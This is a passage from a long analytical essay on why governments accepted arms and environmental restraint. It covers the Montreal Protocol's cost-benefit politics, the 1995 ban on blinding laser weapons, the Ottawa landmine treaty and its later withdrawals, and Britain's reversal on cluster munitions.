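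Reagan heard both sides on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions, and the Archive's historians think the economists' study must also have played a major part. The Iran-Contra hearings had weakened conservatives in the administration that month. The Senate voted 80 to 2 that year for a cut of at least half. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, later told Time that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business agreed and that substitutes would have a market.

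The study can't explain why the United States asked for deep cuts, because American negotiators had been asking for them for months before the economists reported. At most, it explains why Hodel failed to reverse the policy.

### What the government expected to gain

Sunstein reports the EPA's own estimates in billions of 1985 dollars. They compare the United States acting alone with a treaty that other countries also obey.

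| | No controls | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 dollars for every dollar it spent. In the decision rule for weapons, B was below zero once the government counted the harm to its own people, so restraint did not depend on reciprocity or morality. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the others do. A country in the American position lost by cheating. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required, which fits this conclusion.

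The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. Acting alone would have kept the ozone layer thicker for several decades, but by 2100 growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all of that gain. Getting everyone else to join was worth another 2.2 trillion dollars.

These numbers are very rough. Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths. The EPA expected more than five million of these deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. Sunstein also attributes the five million figure to the Council of Economic Advisers, but the council claimed only about a million avoided deaths in its memo. The EPA may also have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if its estimate of the benefits was ten times too high, the conclusion would be the same.

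### Montreal, and the end of British and French resistance

More than sixty countries sent delegates to Montreal in September 1987. Britain, France and Italy had led the European Community in urging everyone to "wait and learn", and the Community wanted only a freeze. The United States, Canada, Norway and others replied that some CFCs would stay in the air for a century, so delay would make the eventual cuts more expensive. The delegates compromised on a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons from 1992.

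European resistance ended over the next three years. In 1988 a NASA panel reported that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone was declining worldwide. That September, Thomas called for a complete phase-out (Los Angeles Times, 1988). By the time governments met in London in 1990 and agreed to end CFC production by 2000, the European Community itself was pressing for a firm timetable. ICI had meanwhile come to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity. Because the evidence grew stronger at the same time as the business prospects improved, the timing doesn't show which moved the British government. But Britain had resisted for as long as its main producer stood to lose, which is hard to explain if the government's doubts were only scientific.

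### Paying and pressing the countries that gained less

Poorer countries had much weaker reasons to join. They used few CFCs but wanted refrigerators, and many had mostly dark-skinned populations with less to fear from skin cancer. India and China appealed to fairness, arguing that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. But both could also do real damage by staying out, because their future emissions might cancel everyone else's cuts.

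The Protocol changed these countries' interests in two ways. It gave developing countries ten years in which they could increase their use of CFCs, up to a limit, before they had to cut it. It also restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could therefore sell those refrigerators only to other non-members, and that market shrank as more governments joined. This made staying out more expensive, even for a government that did not care about ozone.

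The third measure was to pay developing countries to convert to substitutes. In March 1989, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, these countries opposed faster cuts because of the cost of substitutes and doubts about the science. A fund then began paying for their conversion, starting with about 400 million dollars, or about 0.02 percent of what the United States expected to gain from other countries' participation. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues more generally that the benefits were so large compared with the costs that rich states could in effect pay poor ones not to build the industry.

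The fund still operates. In November 2026 members agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, including 335 million in unspent money, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Much of it will go to phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

### Objections to the self-interest explanation

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole. The Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet group that prepared Reagan's options, told him in June 1987 that scientists disagreed about the danger. A purely self-interested government can act on uncertain science when restraint is cheap, so the Protocol need not have been the triumph of precaution that some writers consider it. By the EPA's figures, cutting CFCs alone was worth the cost if there was even a 2 percent chance that the predicted harm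 was real.

A better objection is that countries don't make decisions by adding up national costs and benefits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* argues that such totals are of limited use in predicting what Washington will do. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, also disputes Sunstein's view that the lesson of Montreal is to use cost-benefit analysis. Both have a point, because the benefits of restraint had outweighed the costs for years before anyone calculated them. Restraint was politically easy because the people who might have blocked it stood to lose little. American companies expected to sell substitutes, and consumers hardly missed their aerosols.

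Sunstein's best evidence is the contrast with climate change. The American government led efforts to protect the ozone layer but rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, while Britain first obstructed the ozone treaty and later championed Kyoto. Arguments about future generations and harm to poor countries applied to both problems, but the expected costs were very different. Prominent studies found that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it would gain. Daniel Magraw objects in a reply, *The Worst of Times*, that the two problems differ too much for this comparison. That weakens the inference, but it is still hard to explain both governments' reversals by their moral character.

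Morality did enter the American calculation through the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year in the future. A benefit of a million dollars a century from now is worth about 7,600 dollars today at a rate of 5 percent, and about 138,000 dollars at 2 percent. The economist Stephen DeCanio, whom Sunstein cites, points out that the government chose a relatively low rate, which implies some concern for people not yet born.

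This concern may account for much of the total. Sunstein cites a rough estimate from a 1997 Canadian study that the Protocol would prevent 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060. If that is roughly right, most of the five million American deaths in the EPA's forecast would have come after 2060, and the officials who counted them would not live to benefit. Sunstein replies that these were still future Americans. A state that protects its own descendants is acting from self-interest in the usual sense, but only because its officials already think they owe those descendants something.

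Reagan's advisers had counted American deaths, but when he signed the ratification in 1988, he spoke publicly of the health and well-being of "all peoples of the world".

### The ozone layer since Montreal

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

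The ozone hole still varies considerably with the weather. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. In 2026, unusually strong polar winds made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA's scientists say that recovery remains on track and that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

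The treaty's main remaining gap is an exemption that still lets companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that the use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions have not matched these assumptions. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026).

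## Blinding lasers: the American reversal of 1995

Unlike releasing CFCs, blinding enemy soldiers with lasers does not harm a country's own people unless the enemy has lasers too. The United States spent two decades developing such weapons, and in January 1995 it opposed an international ban on them. In October it joined the other members of the CCW in adopting one as the treaty's fourth protocol. Officials gave reasons for the change at the time, but most of the detailed accounts come from people who wanted the ban. The fullest is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the talks. Ann Peters and William Arkin, who wrote *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) and *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), were consultants to the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

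### What the weapons did

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. The disputed weapons used similar light but aimed it at eyes or optical instruments. The lens of the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense and can burn the retina permanently. Binoculars and gunsights gather more light and make the injury worse. The beam is silent, and no goggles give complete protection because a laser can fire at several wavelengths.

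The most advanced American model was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound device mounted on an M-16 rifle and fired from the shoulder. The Army described it as a weapon against enemy optics. Human Rights Watch explained in *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that the beam would overwhelm the sensor of an electronic camera without harming the soldier watching the screen, but would pass through the glass of an ordinary gunsight and burn the eye of the soldier looking through it. The LCMS could burn an eye from 3,000 feet away.

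The American military had prototypes of at least four other models. It sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them. According to Doswald-Beck, the only blinding laser any military had deployed was one that Britain put on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew.

In the spring of 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco offered a laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi. According to the maker's figures, given in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the device weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod and could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. Norinco said in its sales leaflet that one of the laser's main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. American officials, by contrast, always insisted that their own lasers were not designed to blind people.

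### Sweden, the Red Cross and the Army's lawyers

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was already illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

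In September 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully blind an enemy with a laser. The ICRC has reprinted their opinion, *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). W. Hays Parks, who prepared it, began with a real difficulty in the law of war. A soldier may kill an enemy, so it is odd to forbid a wound that leaves the enemy alive. Parks wrote that lasers were "more humane" than shells, mines and bullets, which also blind people and often kill them. In his example, an enemy who used a laser to measure the distance to a tank might blind soldiers riding on it without breaking the law. Parks thought it contradictory to forbid aiming the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. He also cited Sweden's failures to secure a new rule as support, because nobody would need one if blinding were already illegal.

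The ICRC held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity, and at the second they studied the technology and the injuries. For the third, the ICRC brought in surgeons and psychiatrists to compare blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to blind people than to kill them. The evidence weakened that argument. Conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of their casualties, so most victims would otherwise be wounded, not killed. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a soldier blinded by a laser never does, and no artificial eye can restore his sight.

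At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries gave their personal views. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but a large majority wanted a new protocol to the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch, nobody at any of the four meetings argued that the weapons were militarily essential.

Governments were still hard to persuade. Doswald-Beck recalls that many officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians but struggled to accept limits on what one may do to soldiers in combat. Lasers can be aimed precisely and don't kill, so the usual objections to a weapon did not apply. When France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, most governments wanted to discuss only landmines, and Sweden had to press them to leave room for other subjects.

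In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*. The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Few people had heard of laser weapons, and the picture linked lasers to gas, which already carried a strong stigma. Doctors' and veterans' organisations, including the Blinded Veterans Association, joined the campaign.

### From January to October 1995

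By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol. At a preparatory meeting that month, only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". Three members of Congress had asked President Clinton to support a ban, and in February he told them that the subject would distract negotiators from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, since the three were leading campaigners against mines.

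Some people in the military had doubts about the lasers and restricted their use before campaigners had publicised the American programmes. Early in 1995 the Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia, where they were covering the withdrawal of UN troops. Arkin reports that the commander, General Anthony Zinni, forbade the Marines to dazzle anyone with them, although they frightened a crowd by shining one on a man's chest. Human Rights Watch cites press reports that senior defence officials had stopped the use of one laser for "humane reasons". A senior official also mentioned the military's lack of experience with such devices, so the caution may have been partly practical.

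In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, many of them previously secret, and warned that the Army was about to start producing the LCMS. Doswald-Beck writes that the report, the press coverage that followed and further approaches by the ICRC led the Pentagon to review both the weapons and its opposition to a protocol. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry asking him to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. Arkin describes the debate inside the Pentagon that summer as "intense and often emotional".

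On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units, and it hoped eventually to buy about 2,500. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, had personally agreed. The wording seemed to exempt the LCMS, because the Army said it had designed the weapon to target optics, and a soldier looking through a gunsight has enhanced vision. Human Rights Watch suspected that the wording was chosen to allow the weapon.

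The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. Delegates disagreed about the phrase "specifically designed". France thought it covered only weapons whose sole purpose was to blind. The Americans said it also covered lasers for which blinding was one function among several, and the ICRC persuaded them to write this into the text. The change mattered for the LCMS because Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on lasers meant solely to blind would not affect it, since its effect on people was only "ancillary".

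On 5 October, as delegates settled the wording, Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered the Army to end the LCMS programme. The Pentagon announced this on 12 October, and the conference adopted the protocol the next day. A Pentagon spokesman said White had found that the LCMS did not comply with the rule against blinding lasers. The broader definition probably made the programme harder to defend, but the Americans may have accepted the definition because they had already decided to give up the weapon.

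### What the protocol leaves out

Doswald-Beck calls this the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now cite it as a precedent. The 1899 ban on gas shells is arguably an earlier example, and the laser protocol has large gaps.

| Conduct | Under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind the naked eye, even if it has other functions | Forbidden |
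| Selling or giving such a laser to anyone | Forbidden |
| Making or storing one | Allowed |
| Blinding someone by accident with a rangefinder | Allowed, if the state has taken feasible precautions |
| Using a laser against a camera or electronic sensor | Allowed |
| Blinding a soldier through his binoculars | Disputed |
| Dazzling someone temporarily | Allowed |

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

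Sweden, the ICRC and most delegations also wanted a general rule against blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain refused because their soldiers used laser rangefinders every day, and both governments feared that someone who blinded an enemy by accident might be charged with a war crime. Britain said that, to be safe, it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The German delegation answered that soldiers were more likely to be blinded than prosecuted. Peters adds that the draft already exempted accidents and that courts are used to deciding whether someone acted intentionally. The two governments largely prevailed. The final text requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with any laser, but contains no general ban on blinding.

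The dispute about binoculars comes from a phrase that a few delegations added on the evening of 3 October. It exempts "incidental or collateral" blinding, including by lasers "used against optical equipment". Arkin concludes that the law as written protects only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck replies that a laser does nothing to binoculars and blinds the person holding them, so the injury can't be incidental. Her reading fits the words better, but some governments seem to have insisted on the phrase, presumably because they had a use for it. France called it a perversion to use blinding as a method of warfare, yet its president had said that French forces needed lasers to neutralise sensors.

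Delegates also had to define permanent blindness. They chose vision worse than 20/200, which means a person can't see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. An eye specialist whom the ICRC had brought to Vienna told them this scale measures blurring, while a laser destroys part of the retina. Several delegations wanted a number anyway, and one said its weapons designers needed one.

On 1 November, less than three weeks after the conference adopted the protocol, Parks wrote a preliminary legal analysis for the Army. He argued that governments had meant to ban only the mass blinding of soldiers and that blinding an individual enemy was still legal. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained to Perry that this interpretation would make the protocol "meaningless". In May 1996 Perry rejected Parks's reading and wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing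 weapons we are prohibited from using".

Perry's letter did not settle whether blinding was already illegal under existing law. *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a reader's letter to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, responded to a March 1997 article by insisting that the 1988 opinion "remains the position of the United States". The government could accept the new treaty without admitting that blinding had been illegal before it. Perry changed the policy even though the campaigners' argument from existing law had apparently not convinced the Army's lawyers.

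### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon policy official, gave the best short explanation of the reversal in September 1995. He told the *Washington Post* that, whether or not blinding was legal, it made many people "uncomfortable" and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Perry had found few senior officers who thought blinding useful or appropriate.

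Lodal gave a moral reason and a self-interested one without saying which mattered more. He was speaking to a newspaper, so he had some incentive to mention scruples. His admission about military requirements is more credible because it was more awkward for the Pentagon, which by some estimates had spent over 400 million dollars on these weapons and had signed the LCMS contract three weeks earlier. However, the restrictions in Somalia are independent evidence that the moral discomfort was real.

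American officials also feared for their own troops. A Marine Corps planning document warned that Marines using binoculars or rangefinders against an enemy with lasers "risk permanent blindness". Norinco's sales leaflet made this danger much more concrete, and Pentagon counterterrorism officials thought the company was looking for buyers among "rogue states". When the Pentagon announced the end of the LCMS, its spokesman described the ban as a chance to stop "a new and dangerous weapon" from spreading.

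Fear of enemy lasers can't by itself explain the reversal, because for years it had been a reason to build American ones. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned the lasers that the Soviet Union might be developing, but American work on laser weapons continued. The Marine Corps document that warned of blindness was itself a request for a laser weapon. A ban became more attractive once a Chinese company was offering blinding lasers for export. Building another American laser would not keep the Chinese model out of other armies, but a ban on transfers might if China accepted it. American officials could not count on China's acceptance when Perry announced his policy, because China had taken no clear position before the conference and did not agree to negotiate until the first session.

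An obvious objection is that the ban was easy to accept because nobody needed the weapon, and there is a lot of evidence for this. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. A gunner can't easily tell whether he has hit anyone. American forces already had accurate long-range weapons for most of the same tasks, and by July 1995 the Army had still not worked out tactics for the LCMS. Much of this evidence comes from Human Rights Watch, which wanted the weapons to look useless, but Lodal's remark also supports the objection.

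Governments had called the same conference to strengthen the rules on landmines, which were injuring many civilians and causing far more public outrage than blinding lasers. In Vienna they could not agree on mines, yet they banned lasers that had hardly blinded anyone. If moral concern had been enough, they should have made more progress on mines. The most likely reason they did not is that armies relied on mines and could do without blinding lasers.

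Some parts of the military did want lasers. The Marine Corps ranked its proposed laser fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. Lodal could still say that nobody had a requirement for blinding, because the Marines had asked for a weapon against optics and enemy lasers. Such a weapon could still blind a soldier looking through a gunsight, but the distinction allowed officials to renounce blinding without telling the Marines that their request was illegitimate.

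Low military value also doesn't explain the timing of the reversal. Lasers were as limited in January, when Matheson opposed the protocol, as they were in September. In between, Human Rights Watch had revealed the secret programmes, members of Congress had organised, and Norinco had started to advertise. Perry's officials had also found wording that protected rangefinders, which answered Matheson's objection. Public and congressional pressure probably forced senior officials to decide about a programme that had gone on without much oversight. They found no military need that would justify the embarrassment. In the decision rule, B was so small that even a modest M could outweigh it.

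### Dazzlers, and lasers against drones

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and the United States ratified it in 2009. The Pentagon cancelled several blinding lasers after 1995, but it also developed "dazzlers", which are supposed to overwhelm a person's sight only briefly. Just before the protocol came into force, Human Rights Watch warned of an "explosion" of such programmes. It found that the Pentagon was apparently modifying some of the old weapons, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. The physical difference between the two is mostly in power and distance, since a beam that dazzles someone far away can permanently blind someone close to it. Army lawyers continued to defend such devices. In August 2006 their professional journal, The Army Lawyer, published "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons" by Richard Jackson and Jason Hutchinson.

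Lasers still cause diplomatic incidents. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a laser near a disputed reef. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea. China denied both accusations. Neither the Philippines nor Germany reported permanent blindness, so the incidents would probably not have broken the protocol even if the accusations were true. They show that the protocol leaves a lot of room for harassment with lasers.

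No state has openly fielded a laser meant to blind people permanently, so the ban has held in its narrow form. It has not faced a serious test, because no army has had much to gain from breaking it. Lasers have since become more useful against machines, a use the protocol does not restrict. Chapple reports in *Magic Bullet?* that some militaries now deploy them against drones. Keller (2026), in *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*, attributes the American push to waves of Iranian drone attacks. In August 2026 the US military shot down three drug cartel drones with a laser in southern Texas, as Stone (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*. A beam that can destroy a drone can also injure the eyes of people nearby, and the protocol's duty to take precautions applies to these lasers too. As more armies acquire them,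 protection from blinding will increasingly depend on how commanders train their troops rather than on whether the troops have lasers.

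## Antipersonnel mines: the 1997 ban and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In October 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding lasers. The following May they agreed only to modest restrictions on antipersonnel mines, which armies had laid for most of the century. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban on these mines in Ottawa, outside the CCW. The Ottawa Convention, also known as the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. Five members left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments had decided that they needed mines again.

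### An ordinary weapon

An antipersonnel mine contains between 10 and 250 grams of explosive and goes off when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire. It can cost as little as three dollars. According to Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC officials writing in 2025, armies laid antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines to make it dangerous for enemy engineers to clear a path. Armies also used them to steer attackers towards ground that artillery could hit, and to guard places where a commander had too few soldiers to keep watch.

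National military experts convened by the ICRC in January 1994 unanimously agreed that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no workable alternative. They said their own forces used it responsibly and blamed irregular fighters for the civilian casualties. If they were right, the remedy was better discipline, and a ban would penalize armies that already used mines responsibly. The CCW's original mine protocol rested on much the same assumption, since it regulated how armies laid mines but allowed them to keep the weapons.

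### How campaigners changed the question

Red Cross surgeons treated people injured by mines after the armies had left. In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (1991), Coupland and Korver described 757 patients at two Red Cross hospitals. Those who had stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg, and they needed more blood and more time in surgery than the other patients. Those who had picked up a mine had severe injuries to the arms and face. The ICRC first called for a ban in February 1994, so the surgeons were not gathering evidence for a position it already held.

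In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). They and the ICRC combined the medical evidence with estimates of the scale of the problem. The US State Department estimated that 84 million uncleared mines lay in 64 countries and that there were 2,000 mine victims a month. The UN calculated that clearing the mines at current rates would take 1,100 years and cost 33 billion dollars. It also estimated that a mine was at least ten times more likely to hurt a civilian after a war than a combatant during one.

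The totals were guesses, and probably much too high. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Even allowing for faster clearance, that is hard to reconcile with a task expected to take eleven centuries. But the campaign did not depend on the totals, because survivors gave governments evidence that was much harder to dispute. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine as a soldier, spoke for the campaign abroad and helped to collect its Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

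Campaigners also compared mines with weapons that already carried a stigma, calling them weapons of mass destruction in slow motion. Price calls this technique grafting, because it attaches a new norm to an established one. The ICRC made a similar comparison, writing that over fifty years mines had probably killed and injured more people than nuclear and chemical weapons combined. The same is true of rifles, so the comparison is a weak argument for a ban. It worked by associating mines with weapons people already condemned, as the ICRC's brochure on laser weapons did with its photograph of gassed soldiers.

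More importantly, campaigners changed the question governments had to answer. Diplomats had been asking how to make armies lay mines properly. Campaigners replied that a farmer can set off even a carefully laid mine as easily as a soldier can, and that mines stay dangerous after a war ends. If so, rules for proper use could not solve the problem, and the burden of proof shifted to defence ministries.

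### Officers against the mine

Most ministries had no study to offer. The ICRC tried to supply one with *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996). Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier, wrote most of it. He had worked in combat engineering and weapons research before advising the UN on clearing mines. He compared what military doctrine expected of antipersonnel mines with what they had achieved in 26 conflicts since 1940.

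Blagden found no war in which the mines had played a major part in the outcome, even when armies laid them on a massive scale. At best, they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Properly laying, marking, watching and maintaining a minefield took a great deal of money and labour, and the minefield restricted the movements of the army that had laid it. He also found that hardly anyone, including the armies of rich countries, had followed the law or their own doctrine. This undercut the claim that only irregular fighters were to blame.

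One Australian minefield shows how badly mines could harm the army that laid them. Australian troops laid an 11-kilometre barrier of mines in southern Vietnam and later had to remove it. Between 1967 and 1971, mines of the type used there killed 55 Australian soldiers and injured about 250. Tollefsen and Evans attribute about a tenth of all Australian casualties in the Vietnam War to this minefield.

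In February 1996 the ICRC, which had decided two years earlier to support a ban, convened serving and retired officers from eight countries in Geneva. They unanimously endorsed the conclusions of *Friend or Foe?* in a personal capacity, and other commanders added their names later. The experts of January 1994 had unanimously taken the opposite view, so officers' opinions evidently depended a good deal on who attended.

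The study had other limits. Blagden used only open sources, and he found little evidence of effects partly because historians had written little about what antipersonnel mines did in battle. He also judged mines by whether they decided wars, which hardly any single infantry weapon does. A small country might want mines only to delay an invader for a few days until its reservists or allies arrive, and mines could do that without deciding the war. Still, Blagden at least checked the claim that mines were essential, which governments had been asserting to block a ban.

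In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders took the argument to President Bill Clinton in an open letter in the *New York Times*. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid for its publication. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They called a ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible". Politicians who shared the campaigners' concern for the victims could now quote generals to colleagues who cared only about the army.

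The officers still in charge disagreed, and in July 1997 the Joint Chiefs and the regional commanders wrote to the Senate to oppose a bill that would have restricted American use of mines. Retired generals could speak more freely than serving ones, but they would not be held responsible for the next war. Neither letter contained much new evidence.

### Belgium, Canada and Britain

Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, when members of parliament acted after a campaign by the aid group Handicap International. Moral pressure explains the timing better than self-interest does, because Belgium already had little to lose from a ban before 1995. It had once been an important producer of mines, but its main manufacturer had collapsed in 1990, and nobody was proposing to mine its borders.

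In November 1995, while Canada's defence officials still supported mines, Foreign Minister André Ouellet said publicly that the country should get rid of its own. The government announced a moratorium two months later. In October 1996 Ouellet's successor, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. He closed it by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty. Global Rift describes Canada's method as a partnership with campaigners and with small and middle powers, deliberately outside the UN bodies that decide by consensus.

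A reluctant state could now only stay away, so Axworthy could offer a complete prohibition, but it would bind only the governments that accepted it. Canada had few reasons of its own to keep mines, since its only land neighbour was an ally and the stockpile it destroyed held just 92,551.

Britain had more to give up, because its army expected to fight abroad. In 1996 the Conservative government supported a worldwide ban in principle but wanted to keep mines that destroyed themselves after a set time. In January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a cleared minefield in Angola, and a junior minister called her a "loose cannon". Labour won the election on 1 May with a promise to act. On 21 May Foreign Secretary Robin Cook announced that Britain would stop making and trading in mines and would destroy its stocks by 2005.

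Britain changed its policy because the voters had replaced the government, not because of military advice. In those three weeks no threat to Britain had disappeared, and the army had not concluded that mines were useless. Labour had chosen its policy while banning mines was a popular cause, so electoral self-interest and conviction are hard to separate.

### The American exception in Korea

The campaign was at least as strong in the United States. In 1992 Senator Patrick Leahy, who later challenged the Pentagon's reading of the laser protocol, persuaded Congress to suspend mine exports. Clinton told the United Nations in 1994 that he wanted to eliminate antipersonnel mines eventually. But when negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish the Ottawa text, the American delegation asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, a right to withdraw in wartime, and permission to keep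 the antipersonnel mines that American forces packed with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

The Pentagon argued that mines would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, close to the border, until reinforcements arrived. One signatory of the 1996 letter, James Hollingsworth, had commanded troops in Korea and did not believe its defence depended on mines. The other American demands also suggest that Korea was not the only obstacle. The request about mixed packages of mines would have protected a weapon that American forces might use anywhere.

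The US government had accepted that most mines were indefensible and had spent years telling other governments so. It changed its exports and rhetoric as a result, but the president still would not overrule serving commanders about a place where they expected to fight.

### Had campaigners taught states new interests?

Price argues that the campaign not only embarrassed governments but also taught them what their interests were. Officials had inherited mines without asking what purpose they served, and campaigners led them to see mines as a humanitarian disaster with doubtful military value. On this account, an analyst who treats a state's interests as fixed misses that the campaign changed them.

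This account fits Canada and Britain fairly well, but it fits the states that stayed out less well. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and the two Koreas all had long or disputed borders, or expected a large land war. If campaigners had changed how governments understood mines in general, they should not have failed so regularly where mines looked most useful. Price could answer that campaigners taught the governments in Moscow and Beijing nothing because they had little access to officials or the public there. That would not explain the United States, where campaigners had access, money, and the support of famous generals and members of Congress.

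Some states did join despite a dangerous neighbour. Greece and Turkey, which had mined their common border, deposited their papers to join on the same day in 2003. Reciprocity succeeded there because each gave up mines as the other did. Finland had no such assurance from Russia, which never joined and with which it shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres. In 1997 Finland was the only member of the European Union that did not sign.

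Finland still joined the ban in 2012. In *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, Majamaa (2017) writes that it did so despite an overwhelming belief that its defence depended on mines. He attributes the decision to a broader idea of security, in which a small country's vital interests include a strong and cohesive international community. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, the government sent its bill to parliament in August 2011, and the army destroyed its last mines in August 2015. Finland had also given itself years to buy replacements.

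If Majamaa is right, Finland accepted a military disadvantage for the sake of good standing with its partners, without being persuaded that mines were useless or that keeping them was wrong. This is closer to what Price calls emulation than to teaching. The government's reason for restraint could therefore weaken if its partners changed their minds or Russia became more dangerous.

### Britain and cluster munitions

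A second British reversal, on cluster munitions, shows more precisely how campaigners could persuade a defence ministry that wanted to keep its weapons. These munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Britain had used them in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. When Norway began negotiations for a ban in 2007, Britain gave up its older types but kept others that it called reliable, including the M85, a bomblet designed to destroy itself if it did not explode on landing.

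The British government had defended the M85 as reliable, and so had accepted that unreliable cluster munitions were wrong. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, and researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid found many of them unexploded on the ground. British officials then had to abandon either the weapon or their own standard. In May 2008, during the final talks in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up the remaining types, and Britain joined the ban on cluster munitions.

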